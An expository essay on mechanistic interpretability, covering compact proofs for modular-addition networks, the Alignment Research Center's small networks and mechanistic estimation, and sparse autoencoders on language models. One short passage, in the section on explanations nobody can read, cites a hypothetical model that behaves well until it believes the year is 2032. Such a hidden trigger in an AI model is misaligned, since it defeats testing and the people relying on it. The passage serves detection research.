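Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, suggest judging an explanation by how much it shortens a proof of the network's accuracy. Researchers turn the explanation into a program that examines the weights and calculates an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. According to *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a good explanation should produce a guarantee close to the true accuracy while requiring little computation. A wrong explanation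 produces a weak guarantee but not a false one, because the program must allow for every way in which the network departs from the explanation. Surprise accounting, which researchers have tried on even smaller networks, also counts an explanation's length against it.

Gross and colleagues tested the idea on small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers. They found preliminary evidence that better understanding led to shorter proofs, although the proofs gave them no fundamentally new insight into the networks. The main obstacle was that small errors with no apparent pattern added up. Suppose an explanation has ten steps, and each is wrong by 0.1 in an unpredictable direction. The errors will usually partly cancel, leaving a total of about 0.3, but a proof must allow for a total of 1. If the right answer leads by 0.5, the proof will fail even though the network will usually answer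 correctly.

*Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) applied the same standard to the neurons of a pizza network with a modulus of 59. Zhong and colleagues had tried every input to establish that these neurons double the angle, so their explanation of this step was, in effect, a table of results. Checking all 3,481 inputs takes roughly 228 million multiplications, because the network has 512 neurons and each one receives 128 numbers. Yip and colleagues wanted an explanation that researchers could check in a number of steps proportional to the number of weights plus the number of inputs, a sum of about 69,000.

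They found that the neurons approximate an integral, the area under a curve. Each neuron has its own preferred angle $\phi$. It responds most strongly when the midpoint is in a particular direction, and it adds to the score of each answer according to twice its own angle. With enough neurons, the total approaches

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\theta}{2} + \phi\right)\right]\cos(\gamma + 2\phi)\, d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(\theta - \gamma),$$

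where $\theta/2$ is the midpoint's angle and $\gamma$ is the angle of the candidate answer. The result is largest when $\gamma = \theta$, so the neurons have doubled the angle.

Even five neurons can do this fairly well. Suppose their preferred angles are 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, and the midpoint is at 36 degrees. Only the neurons at 0 and 72 degrees are active, and both output 0.81. For a candidate answer at 72 degrees, each has a weight of 0.31, so the score is $0.81 \times 0.31 + 0.81 \times 0.31 = 0.50$. For a candidate at 0 degrees, the weights are 1 and −0.81, so the score is 0.15. The answer at twice the midpoint's angle gets the highest score, although no single neuron doubles the angle.

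In the real network, each neuron is like a narrow rectangle under the curve. The slope of the curve is limited, so a narrow rectangle can't miss the true area by much. Yip and colleagues added up the largest possible error from each rectangle to get an upper bound on the total error for every input, without running the network on any of them. The bound was between 48% and 70% of the integral's typical size, depending on the frequency. When they ran the network on every input, the actual error was between 3% and 5%.

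The proof is an achievement because a bound below 100% shows that the explanation captures something about how the neurons work. But the bound is ten to sixteen times the actual error. Yip and colleagues attribute the difference to their incomplete understanding of the integration. The errors partly cancel where some rectangles overlap and others leave gaps, but the researchers couldn't find an efficient way to account for this. Their bound also covers only how well the neurons approximate the integral, so it does not prove that the whole network adds correctly.

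The explanation applied to more than one network. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks, and in 100 of them each neuron's main frequency was the same in its input and its output. They checked each frequency in these 100 networks separately. The actual errors were below 10% in 82% of cases. The median bound in those cases was 40%, compared with 85% for a simple bound that did not use the integral.

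They also explained why the clock formula fitted their main network's final scores better than the pizza formula did, even though the network used the pizza method. The fit was 0.98 out of 1 for the clock formula and 0.86 for the pizza formula, so a researcher who looked only at the scores would have named the wrong algorithm. Most neurons also respond weakly to a second frequency, twice their main one. This adds to the right answer's score when the two numbers are nearly opposite each other, which is where the pizza method is weak. For example, if the modulus is 7 and the second wave is a fifth as strong as the first, the second wave raises the factor in front of the score from 0.22 to 0.40 for 3 and 6, and lowers it from 1 to 0.8 for 1 and 1. The scores then depend less on the difference between the inputs, as they would in a clock.

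A compact proof is therefore a demanding test of whether an explanation matches the weights, but it does not test whether people can follow the explanation. A computer could check a short proof that nobody found illuminating. The description of the clock is easy to follow but provides no guarantee by itself.

### One algorithm or several

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) argues that the clock and the pizza are versions of a single algorithm. It compares that algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 14 is the only number from 0 to 14 that leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 and a remainder of 4 when divided by 5.

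This exact method doesn't work for a prime modulus such as 7, because it needs a modulus that splits into smaller factors. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. At frequency 1, the numbers go around the circle in the order 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6. At frequency 2, the order is 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3. Suppose one neuron is active when the answer is 2 or one of its neighbours on the first circle, 1 and 3. Another is active when the answer is 2 or one of its neighbours on the second circle, 5 and 6. If both neurons are active, the answer must be 2.

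Clock and pizza networks both combine overlapping groups of this kind. McCracken and colleagues renumbered the inputs to compare neurons with different frequencies, and found that neurons from clocks, pizzas and simpler networks without attention had essentially the same pattern. Replacing the neurons' inputs with fitted waves usually preserved accuracy in networks with one to four layers, though the later layers of transformers required more complicated waves.

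They also proved how many frequencies are enough for a network, assuming that its scores are sums of equally strong waves with randomly chosen frequencies. For a modulus of 113, four frequencies are enough for the right answer to lead every other answer by at least 0.4, out of a maximum score of 4, in at least half of all random choices. A modulus a hundred times larger needs only eight frequencies for a lead of 0.8 out of a maximum of 8. The number of frequencies in trained networks also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus, as the theory predicts.

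This is good evidence that the networks have something important in common, and it supports a modest form of Olah and colleagues' claim that similar circuits form in different networks. But clock and pizza still differ, and someone who knows only the shared algorithm can't tell whether a network will do badly on numbers on opposite sides of a circle. Williams and colleagues' point about mechanisms inside mechanisms applies because the overlapping groups, the midpoints and the approximate integral can all be parts of a correct explanation of one pizza network, at different levels of detail.

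Agreement about one task also doesn't guarantee agreement about related ones. *A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) extended the earlier work from modular addition to other mathematical groups, such as the ways of reordering a list. McCracken and colleagues report that another team later reverse-engineered networks trained on reordering under identical conditions and concluded that the networks used a different algorithm. McCracken's team suspects that overlapping groups will explain these networks too, but has not tested the range of tasks between modular addition and reordering.

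### Explaining and predicting

The rule "add and take the remainder" predicts what an undamaged network will do, but an explanation of its mechanism can also predict what happens when someone changes it. When Zhong and colleagues left a pizza network with only one circle, its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two inputs. A clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Both results follow from the explanations but can't be worked out from the rule for addition.

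The explanation also helped account for grokking, an abrupt improvement on new questions, which this network showed after about 10,000 passes through its training data. Nanda and colleagues tested earlier versions of the network, measuring how well each performed with only the five important frequencies and how much worse it did without them. They found that the circuit for adding angles began forming after about 1,400 passes and grew steadily while the network's answers to new questions remained poor. The abrupt improvement came later, as training removed the memorised answers that were interfering with the circuit.

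This explains why the change looked sudden, but it doesn't predict when the change will happen. The researchers had to find the five frequencies in the finished network before they could look for them in earlier versions, and they say they lack a general way to predict when a network will improve. They also did much of the analysis by hand, with measurements designed for this one task.

Some basic facts remain unexplained even for these networks. A one-layer network without attention that receives the numbers in a fixed code learns every available frequency (29 for a modulus of 59). A network that can learn its own code for the numbers, or that has a second layer, uses far fewer. McCracken and colleagues discovered this by training the networks and counting the frequencies, but they do not know why it happens.

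## Where complete explanation stops: networks of 10, 32 and 432 weights

Nobody has fully explained one network with 432 weights, although people can describe in a sentence how a network with 226,000 weights adds two numbers. The 432-weight network comes from the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* (January 2026), a collection of small trained networks with between 8 and 1,408 weights each. The centre is a non-profit that wants to verify that AI systems will not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. Its researchers believe they more or less fully understand a network with 32 weights. They say they have failed to fully understand the 432-weight network, which is the next largest on which they have spent much effort.

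They published the collection because they think ambitious researchers have worked too little on fully understanding slightly complex networks and too much on partly understanding extremely complex ones. They argue that explaining a network with a few hundred weights probably has to become easy before anyone can explain a model with billions.

The three networks they discuss all do the same task, which is to find the position of the second-largest number in a list. For the list 3, 1, 5, 4 the right answer is the fourth position. The networks are recurrent, meaning that they read one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step:

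$$h_0 = 0, \qquad h_{t+1} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{hh}h_t + W^{hi}x_t), \qquad \text{scores} = W^{oh}h_n.$$

Here $x_t$ is the number the network reads at step $t$, and $h_t$ holds the activations of its $d$ neurons. After $n$ numbers, the weights $W^{oh}$ turn the activations into one score per position, and the network's answer is the position with the highest score. The network has $d$ weights from the input to the neurons, $d^2$ between neurons and $nd$ from the neurons to the scores. A network with two neurons that reads two numbers therefore has $2 + 4 + 4 = 10$ weights. One with four neurons and three numbers has 32, and one with sixteen neurons and ten numbers has 432.

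### An explanation as an estimate

For the Alignment Research Center, explaining why a network is accurate means working out its accuracy from its weights. A mechanistic estimate is one deduced from the network's structure. The usual alternative is sampling, in which researchers run the network on random inputs and count the right answers. Mechanistic estimates can be very crude. If a network chooses between ten positions, one could estimate its accuracy at 10% without looking at its weights.

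The centre judges these estimates by comparing their squared error with that of sampling, given the same amount of computation, and by surprise accounting. Surprise accounting adds up, in bits, the coincidences that remain once someone has the explanation. A coincidence with a one in two chance counts as 1 bit, and one with a one in 1,024 chance counts as 10. The total includes every check in the explanation that could easily have come out differently, plus whatever the explanation leaves surprising about the network's accuracy.

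The centre considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that went into it. For example, trying a million random networks and keeping the most accurate one amounts to about 20 bits of selection. A 20-bit explanation would completely account for that network's accuracy, but a 500-bit explanation would leave many facts as separate coincidences when they must have a common cause.

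### Ten weights

The smallest of the three networks takes two numbers, $x_0$ and $x_1$, and is wrong only about once in 13,000 pairs. The first step in explaining this accuracy is to rescale its two neurons, A and B, so that the input weights are exactly $+1$ and $-1$, which changes the weights but not the function. Each neuron's weight from its own previous activation is between $-1$ and 0, and its weight from the other neuron is at least 1. A raises the score of the first position and lowers that of the second, and B does the opposite.

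The simplest network with this pattern has only weights of $+1$ and $-1$. If the inputs are 3 and then 5, neuron A first outputs 3 and neuron B outputs 0. At the next step, A receives $-3 + 5 = 2$ and B receives $3 - 5 = -2$, so A outputs 2 and B outputs 0. The scores are 2 and $-2$, and the network correctly picks the first position. In general, A ends with $x_1 - x_0$ when that is positive, and B ends with $x_0 - x_1$ when that is positive, so this hand-built network is always right.

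Training does not produce such neat weights. As a made-up example, suppose A's weight from itself is $-0.8$, B's weight from A is 1.2, and all the output weights are 0.5 or $-0.5$. If $x_0$ is positive, the second position's lead over the first is a different formula in each of three regions:

| Region | Active neurons | Lead of the second position |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ below $0.8x_0$ | B | $1.2x_0 - x_1$ |
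| $x_1$ between $0.8x_0$ and $1.2x_0$ | A and B | $2x_0 - 2x_1$ |
| $x_1$ above $1.2x_0$ | A | $0.8x_0 - x_1$ |

In the outer regions, the two numbers are far enough apart that the formulas give the right sign even though their two coefficients don't match. The coefficients have to match only in the middle region. Negative values of $x_0$ give three more regions of the same kind.

In the trained network, the coefficients in the two middle regions match to within about one part in 2,048 ($2^{11}$), so it makes mistakes only on numbers that are almost equal, such as 1 and 1.0003. The inputs are independent draws from a standard Gaussian (bell curve), so a pair plotted as a point on a plane is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The network is wrong in two thin wedges between the line where the numbers are equal and the line where its answer switches. Together the wedges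 span about 1/2,048 of a radian. A full turn is $2\pi$ radians, so the estimated error rate is 1 in $2\pi \times 2{,}048$, or roughly 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. This estimate took a few calculations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs.

| What the researchers checked | Surprise |
|---|---|
| The signs of all ten weights, and whether each of the four weights between neurons was larger or smaller than 1 in size | 14 bits |
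| Which coefficient was larger in each of the four outer regions | 4 bits |
| That the coefficients matched to one part in $2^{11}$ in each of the two middle regions | 22 bits |

The rescaling and the algebra add nothing, because they would work for any weights. The total is about 40 bits. (The 4 bits may be unnecessary. In the made-up example, knowing that 1.2 is more than 1 and 0.8 is less than 1 already settles which coefficient is larger.)

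The centre says that 40 bits plausibly matches the selection that training applied, since training probably had to make the middle coefficients almost equal. Nobody measured that selection, so even here the claim of full understanding is partly a judgement.

### Why nobody can check every region of a deeper network

This explanation covers six regions one by one, which is practical only because there are so few. The number of regions can grow exponentially with the number of steps, as it did with depth in the tent-shaped graph.

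If a network has a million regions and each needs a one-bit check, the explanation comes to a million bits. But 432 weights stored at 32 bits each hold only 13,824 bits, and training cannot have selected more than that. Such an explanation would fail the centre's test for full understanding even if every check came out right. It would also fail the other test, because it would be slower than sampling.

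The 32-weight network, which finds the second-largest of three numbers with 98.5% accuracy, is already deep enough that the centre would not accept an explanation that simply goes through the regions one by one. The centre's researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The tidy ten-weight network illustrates this with an exact symmetry. If both inputs change sign, the two neurons swap roles and the two scores swap places, so whatever someone proves for positive $x_0$ also holds for negative $x_0$, and only three of the six regions need to be checked. In a trained network the halves match only roughly, and the mismatch adds to the error of the estimate.

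The researchers produced two estimates for this network, which relied on different symmetries and took different amounts of computation. The estimates roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. The researchers think they "more-or-less" fully understand the network, but say this is less clear than for the ten-weight network. They also used their analysis to build a network by hand that is 99.99% accurate, which is good evidence that they had identified what the trained network was approximating.

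### Five neurons out of sixteen

The 432-weight network finds the second-largest of ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. It has too many regions to check, even when symmetries reduce the number, so the researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable function. They numbered the neurons from 0 to 15.

Neurons 2 and 4 depend almost entirely on each other and the input. To a good approximation, neuron 2 takes the sum of their previous activations, and neuron 4 takes the new number minus that sum, or zero if the result is negative. Neurons 6 and 7 read from these two. Neuron 6 subtracts the new number from neuron 2's previous activation, and neuron 7 subtracts it from the previous sum of neurons 2 and 4. On the list 3, 1, 5, 4 they behave as follows:

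| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 6 | Neuron 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The outputs of neurons 2 and 4 add up to the largest number so far (or to zero, if every number has been negative). Neuron 4 gives the amount by which the latest number raised that maximum. Neuron 7 gives the gap between the maximum and the latest number, which is 1 at the end because 5 is 1 more than 4. Neuron 6 gives the same gap but leaves out the number just before the latest one. Without the 5, the 4 would be the largest, so neuron 6 outputs 0. Neuron 1 is similar, but leaves out the number that came two places before the latest.

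These leave-one-out maximums suit the task because the one that differs from the rest equals the second-largest number, and its position is that of the largest. For example, leaving out each number of 3, 1, 5, 4 in turn gives maximums of 5, 5, 4 and 5, so the second-largest number is 4 and the largest is in third place. The researchers built a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and reaches 99% accuracy.

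At this point they got stuck. They had decoded five neurons by treating many small weights as zero, but most of the other eleven have too many substantial connections for that. Their hand-built network has 22 neurons and the trained one has 16, and they could not match most of the neurons in one to neurons in the other. The trained network must be doing at least part of the task differently from the hand-built one.

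They also had not dealt with the errors in their approximations. For example, if the weights that carry the running maximum forward were 0.97 instead of 1, a 2 at the start of the list would shrink to about 1.5 by the end, and the network might rank it below a 1.6. Errors like this matter more for neurons that depend on several others.

The Alignment Research Center has challenged other researchers to estimate this network's accuracy mechanistically, as precisely as sampling does. One run takes about 2,900 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 29 million and would typically give the accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. A mechanistic method has to match that precision with the same amount of arithmetic. Since one estimate could be close by luck, the centre suggests testing a method on many copies of the network with random noise added to the weights. For most of the larger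 networks in the collection, it would regard success as a major research breakthrough.

Some readers of the post tried to explain the network. One found that the activations of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 closely follow a weighted sum of the two largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest one appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation in these activations, though only about 95% for some groups of inputs. This reader had not looked at ten of the neurons and did not know how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

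Martin Keane got further by simplifying the inputs. When he set every number except the two largest to zero, the network's accuracy rose to 100%. He found that the network responds differently depending on which of the two comes first. He then worked out which neurons are active at each step, which let him replace the network with a simple linear formula for each pair of positions. A commenter asked him to turn this into an estimate of the accuracy, using patterns deduced from the weights instead of ones observed in the activations. He posted more analysis but was not sure that it answered the request.

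I think his first result shows why the last step is so hard. If the network is always right about two numbers on their own, its errors must come from interference by the other eight. An account of the simplified inputs can explain why the network is usually right, but the figure of 95.3% depends on the interference that the simplification removes.

### The matching sampling principle

The centre believes that a good enough explanation exists for every network, even if people cannot find it by hand. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. It holds that every network has an explanation, no longer than a fixed multiple of the network's own length, from which a mechanistic method can estimate the network's average output at least as well as sampling. More exactly, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, the method may take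 about as long as $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs of the network, and must satisfy

$$(\text{estimate} - \text{true average})^2 \le \varepsilon^2 \times \text{variance of the output}.$$

The right-hand side is the squared error expected from $1/\varepsilon^2$ random samples. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, for instance, the method has to be as accurate as random sampling with 10,000 samples.

An explanation could meet this requirement by simply stating the true average, so the centre requires the same explanation to work, on average, for many randomly chosen questions about the network. A more practical version also requires an algorithm that can find the explanation by following the network's training, using about as much compute as the training itself.

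The centre has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but gives an example of how a mechanistic method differs from sampling. Suppose an explanation suggests that a network's average output is 0, but the network outputs 1 on all of the hundred inputs checked. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic method would change the estimate only for those hundred inputs until there was an explanation of why the others behave the same way.

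Suppose a model causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is $10^{-18}$, so finding one by sampling would take about $10^{18}$ runs. If such an explanation identified the three conditions, we could estimate each probability separately, with about three million samples in all.

The argument for the principle is that a method with a full explanation should never do worse than blind checking, so if it does, the explanation must have missed something. This is plausible, but it makes the conjecture hard to refute, because supporters can attribute any failure to an incomplete explanation. The strongest support would come from methods that succeed on trained networks.

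*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk on the centre's work, describes an early test on transformers with one to four layers. The task was to estimate the chance that a model would favour a particular token, when that chance was between one in 100,000 and one in a billion and the method was limited to about 100,000 runs. A method that used activations from the last hidden layer did better than plain sampling. Importance sampling, which picks inputs that make the event more likely and then corrects for this, did better still. The activation-based method made little use of the earlier layers, so the result reflects the state of the methods in 2024 more than the limits of what is possible.

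### Random networks

The centre has had more success with untrained networks. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimated the average output of multilayer perceptrons with random weights over Gaussian inputs, without running the networks on any input. Their method uses each network's weights to calculate, layer by layer, how its activations are distributed.

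In an example with two neurons, the incoming weights are $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.8, -0.6)$, and the inputs are two independent draws from a standard Gaussian. The two neurons' totals are then also independent standard Gaussians. After the ReLU, each output has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. A neuron in the next layer that adds the first output and subtracts half the second receives a total with a mean of 0.20 and a variance of 0.43. If that total were also Gaussian, the neuron's average output would be 0.37.

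The true average is 0.32, because the total isn't Gaussian. In a layer with hundreds of neurons and random weights, each total is a sum of many small, almost unrelated contributions, so it is much closer to a Gaussian. To correct the remaining error, Wu and colleagues also track higher-order cumulants. Cumulants are a series of numbers that describe a distribution, beginning with means and covariances. The later ones measure departures from a Gaussian, such as lopsidedness. If the method tracks cumulants up to order $K$ in a wide enough network of width $n$, its squared error shrinks in proportion to $1/n^K$. Doubling the width then divides the squared error by 4 when $K$ is 2, and by 16 when $K$ is 4.

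With 256 neurons per layer and two hidden layers, the best versions of the method were around 1,000 times as efficient as sampling. With four hidden layers, they were around 10 to 100 times as efficient, and sometimes more. With eight, the method did worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants, though the theory predicts that it would beat sampling again in wider networks. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the method often takes longer than sampling on a real computer, because no serious attempt was made to optimise it.

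The results for rare events matter more to the centre. In one test, the method used about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. It estimated probabilities of around 1 in 570,000 with a relative error of under 30%, whereas that many samples would usually contain no such event.

### What training changes

Random weights are easier to deal with than trained ones. Training selects weights that work together, so combinations of activations that would be negligible in a random network can become essential.

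Suppose three activations are each $+1$ or $-1$ with equal chance, and the third is always the product of the other two. Each has a mean of zero and no pair is correlated, so a method that tracks only means and covariances would treat them as independent. It would give a probability of one in eight that all three are $+1$, but the true probability is one in four. A third-order cumulant captures this dependence. In a trained network, the important dependence might involve ten neurons, and a layer of 256 contains about $3 \times 10^{17}$ groups of ten, far too many to track.

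The centre suspects that an estimator will need advice about which of these combinations to follow, and that an algorithm could update the advice at every training step. It compares this plan to a proof by induction, in which random networks are part of the "base case" and updating the advice is the "inductive step". It expects the inductive step to be much harder. Wu and colleagues used their estimates to train a small network to imitate a random one. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, possibly because the method's guarantees no longer apply once the weights stop being random.

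The 432-weight network is also difficult because it is very narrow, with only 16 neurons, and reuses the same weights at every step. *Competing with sampling* predicts that even random recurrent networks will be much harder than random multilayer perceptrons, because reusing weights makes complicated structure far more likely to arise by chance.

### An explanation that nobody may be able to read

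The Alignment Research Center does not expect people to understand the explanations it is looking for, because it thinks neural networks generally contain mathematical structures "far too complex to allow for a full human understanding". An explanation could be as long as the network and just as incomprehensible, provided an algorithm could use it to make accurate estimates. This is why the centre describes its approach as "ambitious" and "mechanistic", "but perhaps not as 'interpretability'". It regards its work on the three small networks, in which people looked for meaningful neurons, mainly as a warm-up.

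So the centre agrees with Gao that complete explanations are worth pursuing, and with Hendrycks and Hiscott that people could not hold them in mind. It wants them anyway for safety reasons. Hilton gives the example of a model that behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers might never be able to fake documents from 2032 that convince the model, but a method that works from the weights might still find the part of the network that would change its behaviour.

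### Whether the standard is too strict

By more ordinary standards, researchers already understand a good deal about the 432-weight network. They know what several of its neurons compute and can build a better network from the same idea. Arguably, they lack only the details of how it makes errors. Researchers have reported more success with other networks, under different standards. *Unifying and Verifying Mechanistic Interpretations* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied networks trained on mathematical groups and verified that its explanation applied to a large fraction of them.

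For the centre's purpose, though, the details of how a network goes wrong matter most. An explanation that covers only the typical case does not help estimate the chance of a rare failure. It is also reasonable to expect an explanation to predict accuracy as well as a few thousand test runs do.

This standard does not measure how well people understand a network. Wu and colleagues' method easily beats sampling on some random networks, but it doesn't show what those networks are doing, and because they are untrained there may be little to learn. Someone could also follow every important step in a trained network and still lose to sampling because small errors add up, which also weakened the proofs about the largest of several numbers. Failure on the 432-weight network is therefore strong evidence that current methods cannot produce complete explanations in the centre's sense, but weaker evidence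 about whether people could understand how the network works.

The failure's implications for large language models are also unclear. The centre points out that these models can easily do the same tasks, and considers fully understanding its small networks "practically a prerequisite" for fully understanding a language model. That seems right if the aim is to explain every weight. But a small network may be harder to understand than a larger one that does the same task, because training has to fit several functions into each neuron. The hand-built network is easy to follow partly because it has six more neurons than the trained one. The addition network is far larger than either, and most of its neurons follow one simple formula.

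## How much of a language model's activity known features cover

The Alignment Research Center tries to account for every weight of very small networks. Researchers who study large language models usually try only to find out how much of a model's activity they can describe as a sum of features that people can name. Their main tool has been the sparse autoencoder, which represents a model's activations using a few entries from a large learned dictionary.

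### Rewriting activations as a sum of features

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder takes the activations $x$ from one place in the model and gives each feature in the dictionary a strength, which is zero for most of them. The decoder has one direction for each feature, and adds up these directions in proportion to the strengths:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

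The result $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction. Because of superposition, the dictionary needs many more features than there are activations. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used 73,728 features for Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. That is 32 times the number of activations described.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to reduce the average of

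$$\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1.$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is the sum of the feature strengths multiplied by a number $\lambda$, so it favours reconstructions with few active features. Training does not specify what the features should mean. Afterwards, people or another language model look at the texts that activate each feature and write a label for it.

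In the earlier illustration of superposition, direction A was $(1, 0)$ and direction B was $(-0.5, 0.87)$. Suppose the activations are $(1, 0.2)$. An encoder could give A a strength of 0.9 and leave everything else at zero, which reconstructs the activations as $(0.9, 0)$, with a squared error of $0.1^2 + 0.2^2 = 0.05$. It could also give A a strength of 1.115 and B a strength of 0.23, which reproduces the activations almost exactly.

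| $\lambda$ | Loss with A alone | Loss with A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.067 |
| 0.2 | 0.23 | 0.27 |

Training pushes the autoencoder toward using two features with the smaller $\lambda$ and one with the larger. Researchers choose $\lambda$, so they partly decide how many features appear active. In a popular variant called TopK, they choose this number, $k$, directly, and the autoencoder keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

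The preference for few features can also merge distinct features. Suppose two features at right angles always occur together, each with a strength of 1. Representing them with two dictionary entries would add $2\lambda$ to the loss. A single entry pointing halfway between them would reconstruct the activations equally well with a strength of 1.41, adding only $1.41\lambda$. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, states more generally that, without further assumptions, no method based only on reconstructing activations can reliably separate two features that always occur together in the data.

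### Two ways to measure coverage

The simplest measure is explained variance, which compares the autoencoder's error with the error of always guessing the average activations $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\text{average of } \|x - \bar{x}\|^2}.$$

The fraction of variance explained is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for one that does no better than using the average activation. Researchers also replace the model's real activations with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. They usually compare this drop in performance with the drop from replacing the activations with zeros.

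Suppose the model's loss is normally 2.0, rises to 2.4 with the reconstruction and rises to 10 with zeros. The reconstruction then recovers 95% of the loss, but this percentage is high mainly because zeros raise the loss so much. A rise of 0.4 means that the model typically gives the right token only two thirds of the probability it gave before.

A small reconstruction error can substantially change a model's output because variance measures how large a signal is, and later layers may depend heavily on a small signal. If a direction with 1% of the variance determines whether the model answers yes or no, an autoencoder could explain 99% of the variance and still miss that direction.

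The errors of real autoencoders affect the model's predictions. Wes Gurnee reported in 2024 that they raised the loss more than random changes of the same size. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) note in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* that this difference disappeared when other researchers made a fairer comparison, using changes in the direction from one real set of activations to another. So autoencoder errors seem to raise the loss about as much as other changes in directions that the model uses.

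### Larger dictionaries in 2024

Researchers used early sparse autoencoders to find features for DNA sequences and legal terminology in small transformers. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI applied it to GPT-4, which raised hopes of listing every feature in an advanced model. A complete list might let researchers check, for example, that a model will never lie.

The problem of rare cases also arises with features, where researchers can measure it. Anthropic's researchers looked at families of features such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. How often a member occurred in the text predicted whether a dictionary included it, and rarer members needed a larger dictionary. If reaching features a tenth as common required a dictionary ten times as large, going from features seen once in 100,000 tokens to those seen once in a billion would require one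 10,000 times as large.

More computation could in principle solve that problem, but OpenAI's results suggested that it would not remove all of the reconstruction error. Leo Gao and his colleagues measured how the error fell as the dictionary grew, and the best-fitting curve levelled off above zero. As a made-up example, the error might fall from 0.3 to 0.2, 0.15 and 0.125 with each tenfold increase in dictionary size, but never below 0.1. Gao's team speculated that some of the activity has a denser structure than a sum of a few features can capture.

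### What the dictionaries leave out

Engels and colleagues studied this remainder, which they call dark matter, in two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. They first tested whether a linear formula could predict an autoencoder's error from the original activations. If an autoencoder returned every activation at 90% of its original value, the error would be exactly a tenth of the original activations, so the formula could predict it perfectly.

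Linear formulas predicted between 15% and 72% of the variation in the errors, depending on the autoencoder. The simple shrinkage in the example could not explain this, because the predicted errors often pointed in quite different directions from the activations. Engels and colleagues use the term "nonlinear error" for the part that no linear formula could predict.

The total error shrank as dictionaries grew. But in the middle layers of the Gemma models, the nonlinear error stayed roughly constant for a given number of active features, across several orders of magnitude in dictionary size. In some other layers it fell slightly, though there were too few autoencoders to be sure. Larger dictionaries also did badly on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

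The nonlinear error might contain features that no dictionary has learned yet. To test this, the researchers trained one new autoencoder on the nonlinear error and another on the predictable error. The autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features scored about 5 percentage points lower on interpretability. These differences fit the idea that the nonlinear error is a different kind of thing, but they are small. Both kinds of error worsened the model's predictions roughly in proportion to their size.

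Engels and colleagues then tried to reduce the nonlinear error. They replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best feature strengths, which cut the total unexplained variance by 3% to 5% but hardly changed the nonlinear part. Reconstructions of the activity in earlier components worked better, but they still predicted only 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error. More than a year later, Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave persistent autoencoder error as a reason for abandoning complete reverse-engineering.

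### Whether the features belong to the model

Explaining 80% of a model's activity would mean little if the features were a product of the method. One way to check is to train the same autoencoder twice. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) kept the model, data and data order fixed and changed only the autoencoder's random starting values.

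The researchers paired the features of the two autoencoders one to one, making the pairs as similar as possible. They counted a feature as shared if its direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's in both the encoder and the decoder. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) For Pythia 160M, a small model, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their 32,768 features. For Llama 3 8B, they shared 30% of about 131,000.

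Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity well. The most similar feature in the other autoencoder responded to something unrelated. Any single autoencoder therefore misses some interpretable features.

Paulo and Belrose trained nine sparse autoencoders on Pythia, and about 35% of the features appeared in only one. A defender of sparse autoencoders could say that each run finds a different part of a longer true list, but would have to add that every run finds certain features while others are very hard to find. If each run instead found a random part of the list, with a 42% chance of matching any given feature, only about 1% of a dictionary's features would remain unmatched after eight more runs. The features that were active least often tended to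 be unshared, which is some evidence that rarer features are harder to find, although some unshared features were active often.

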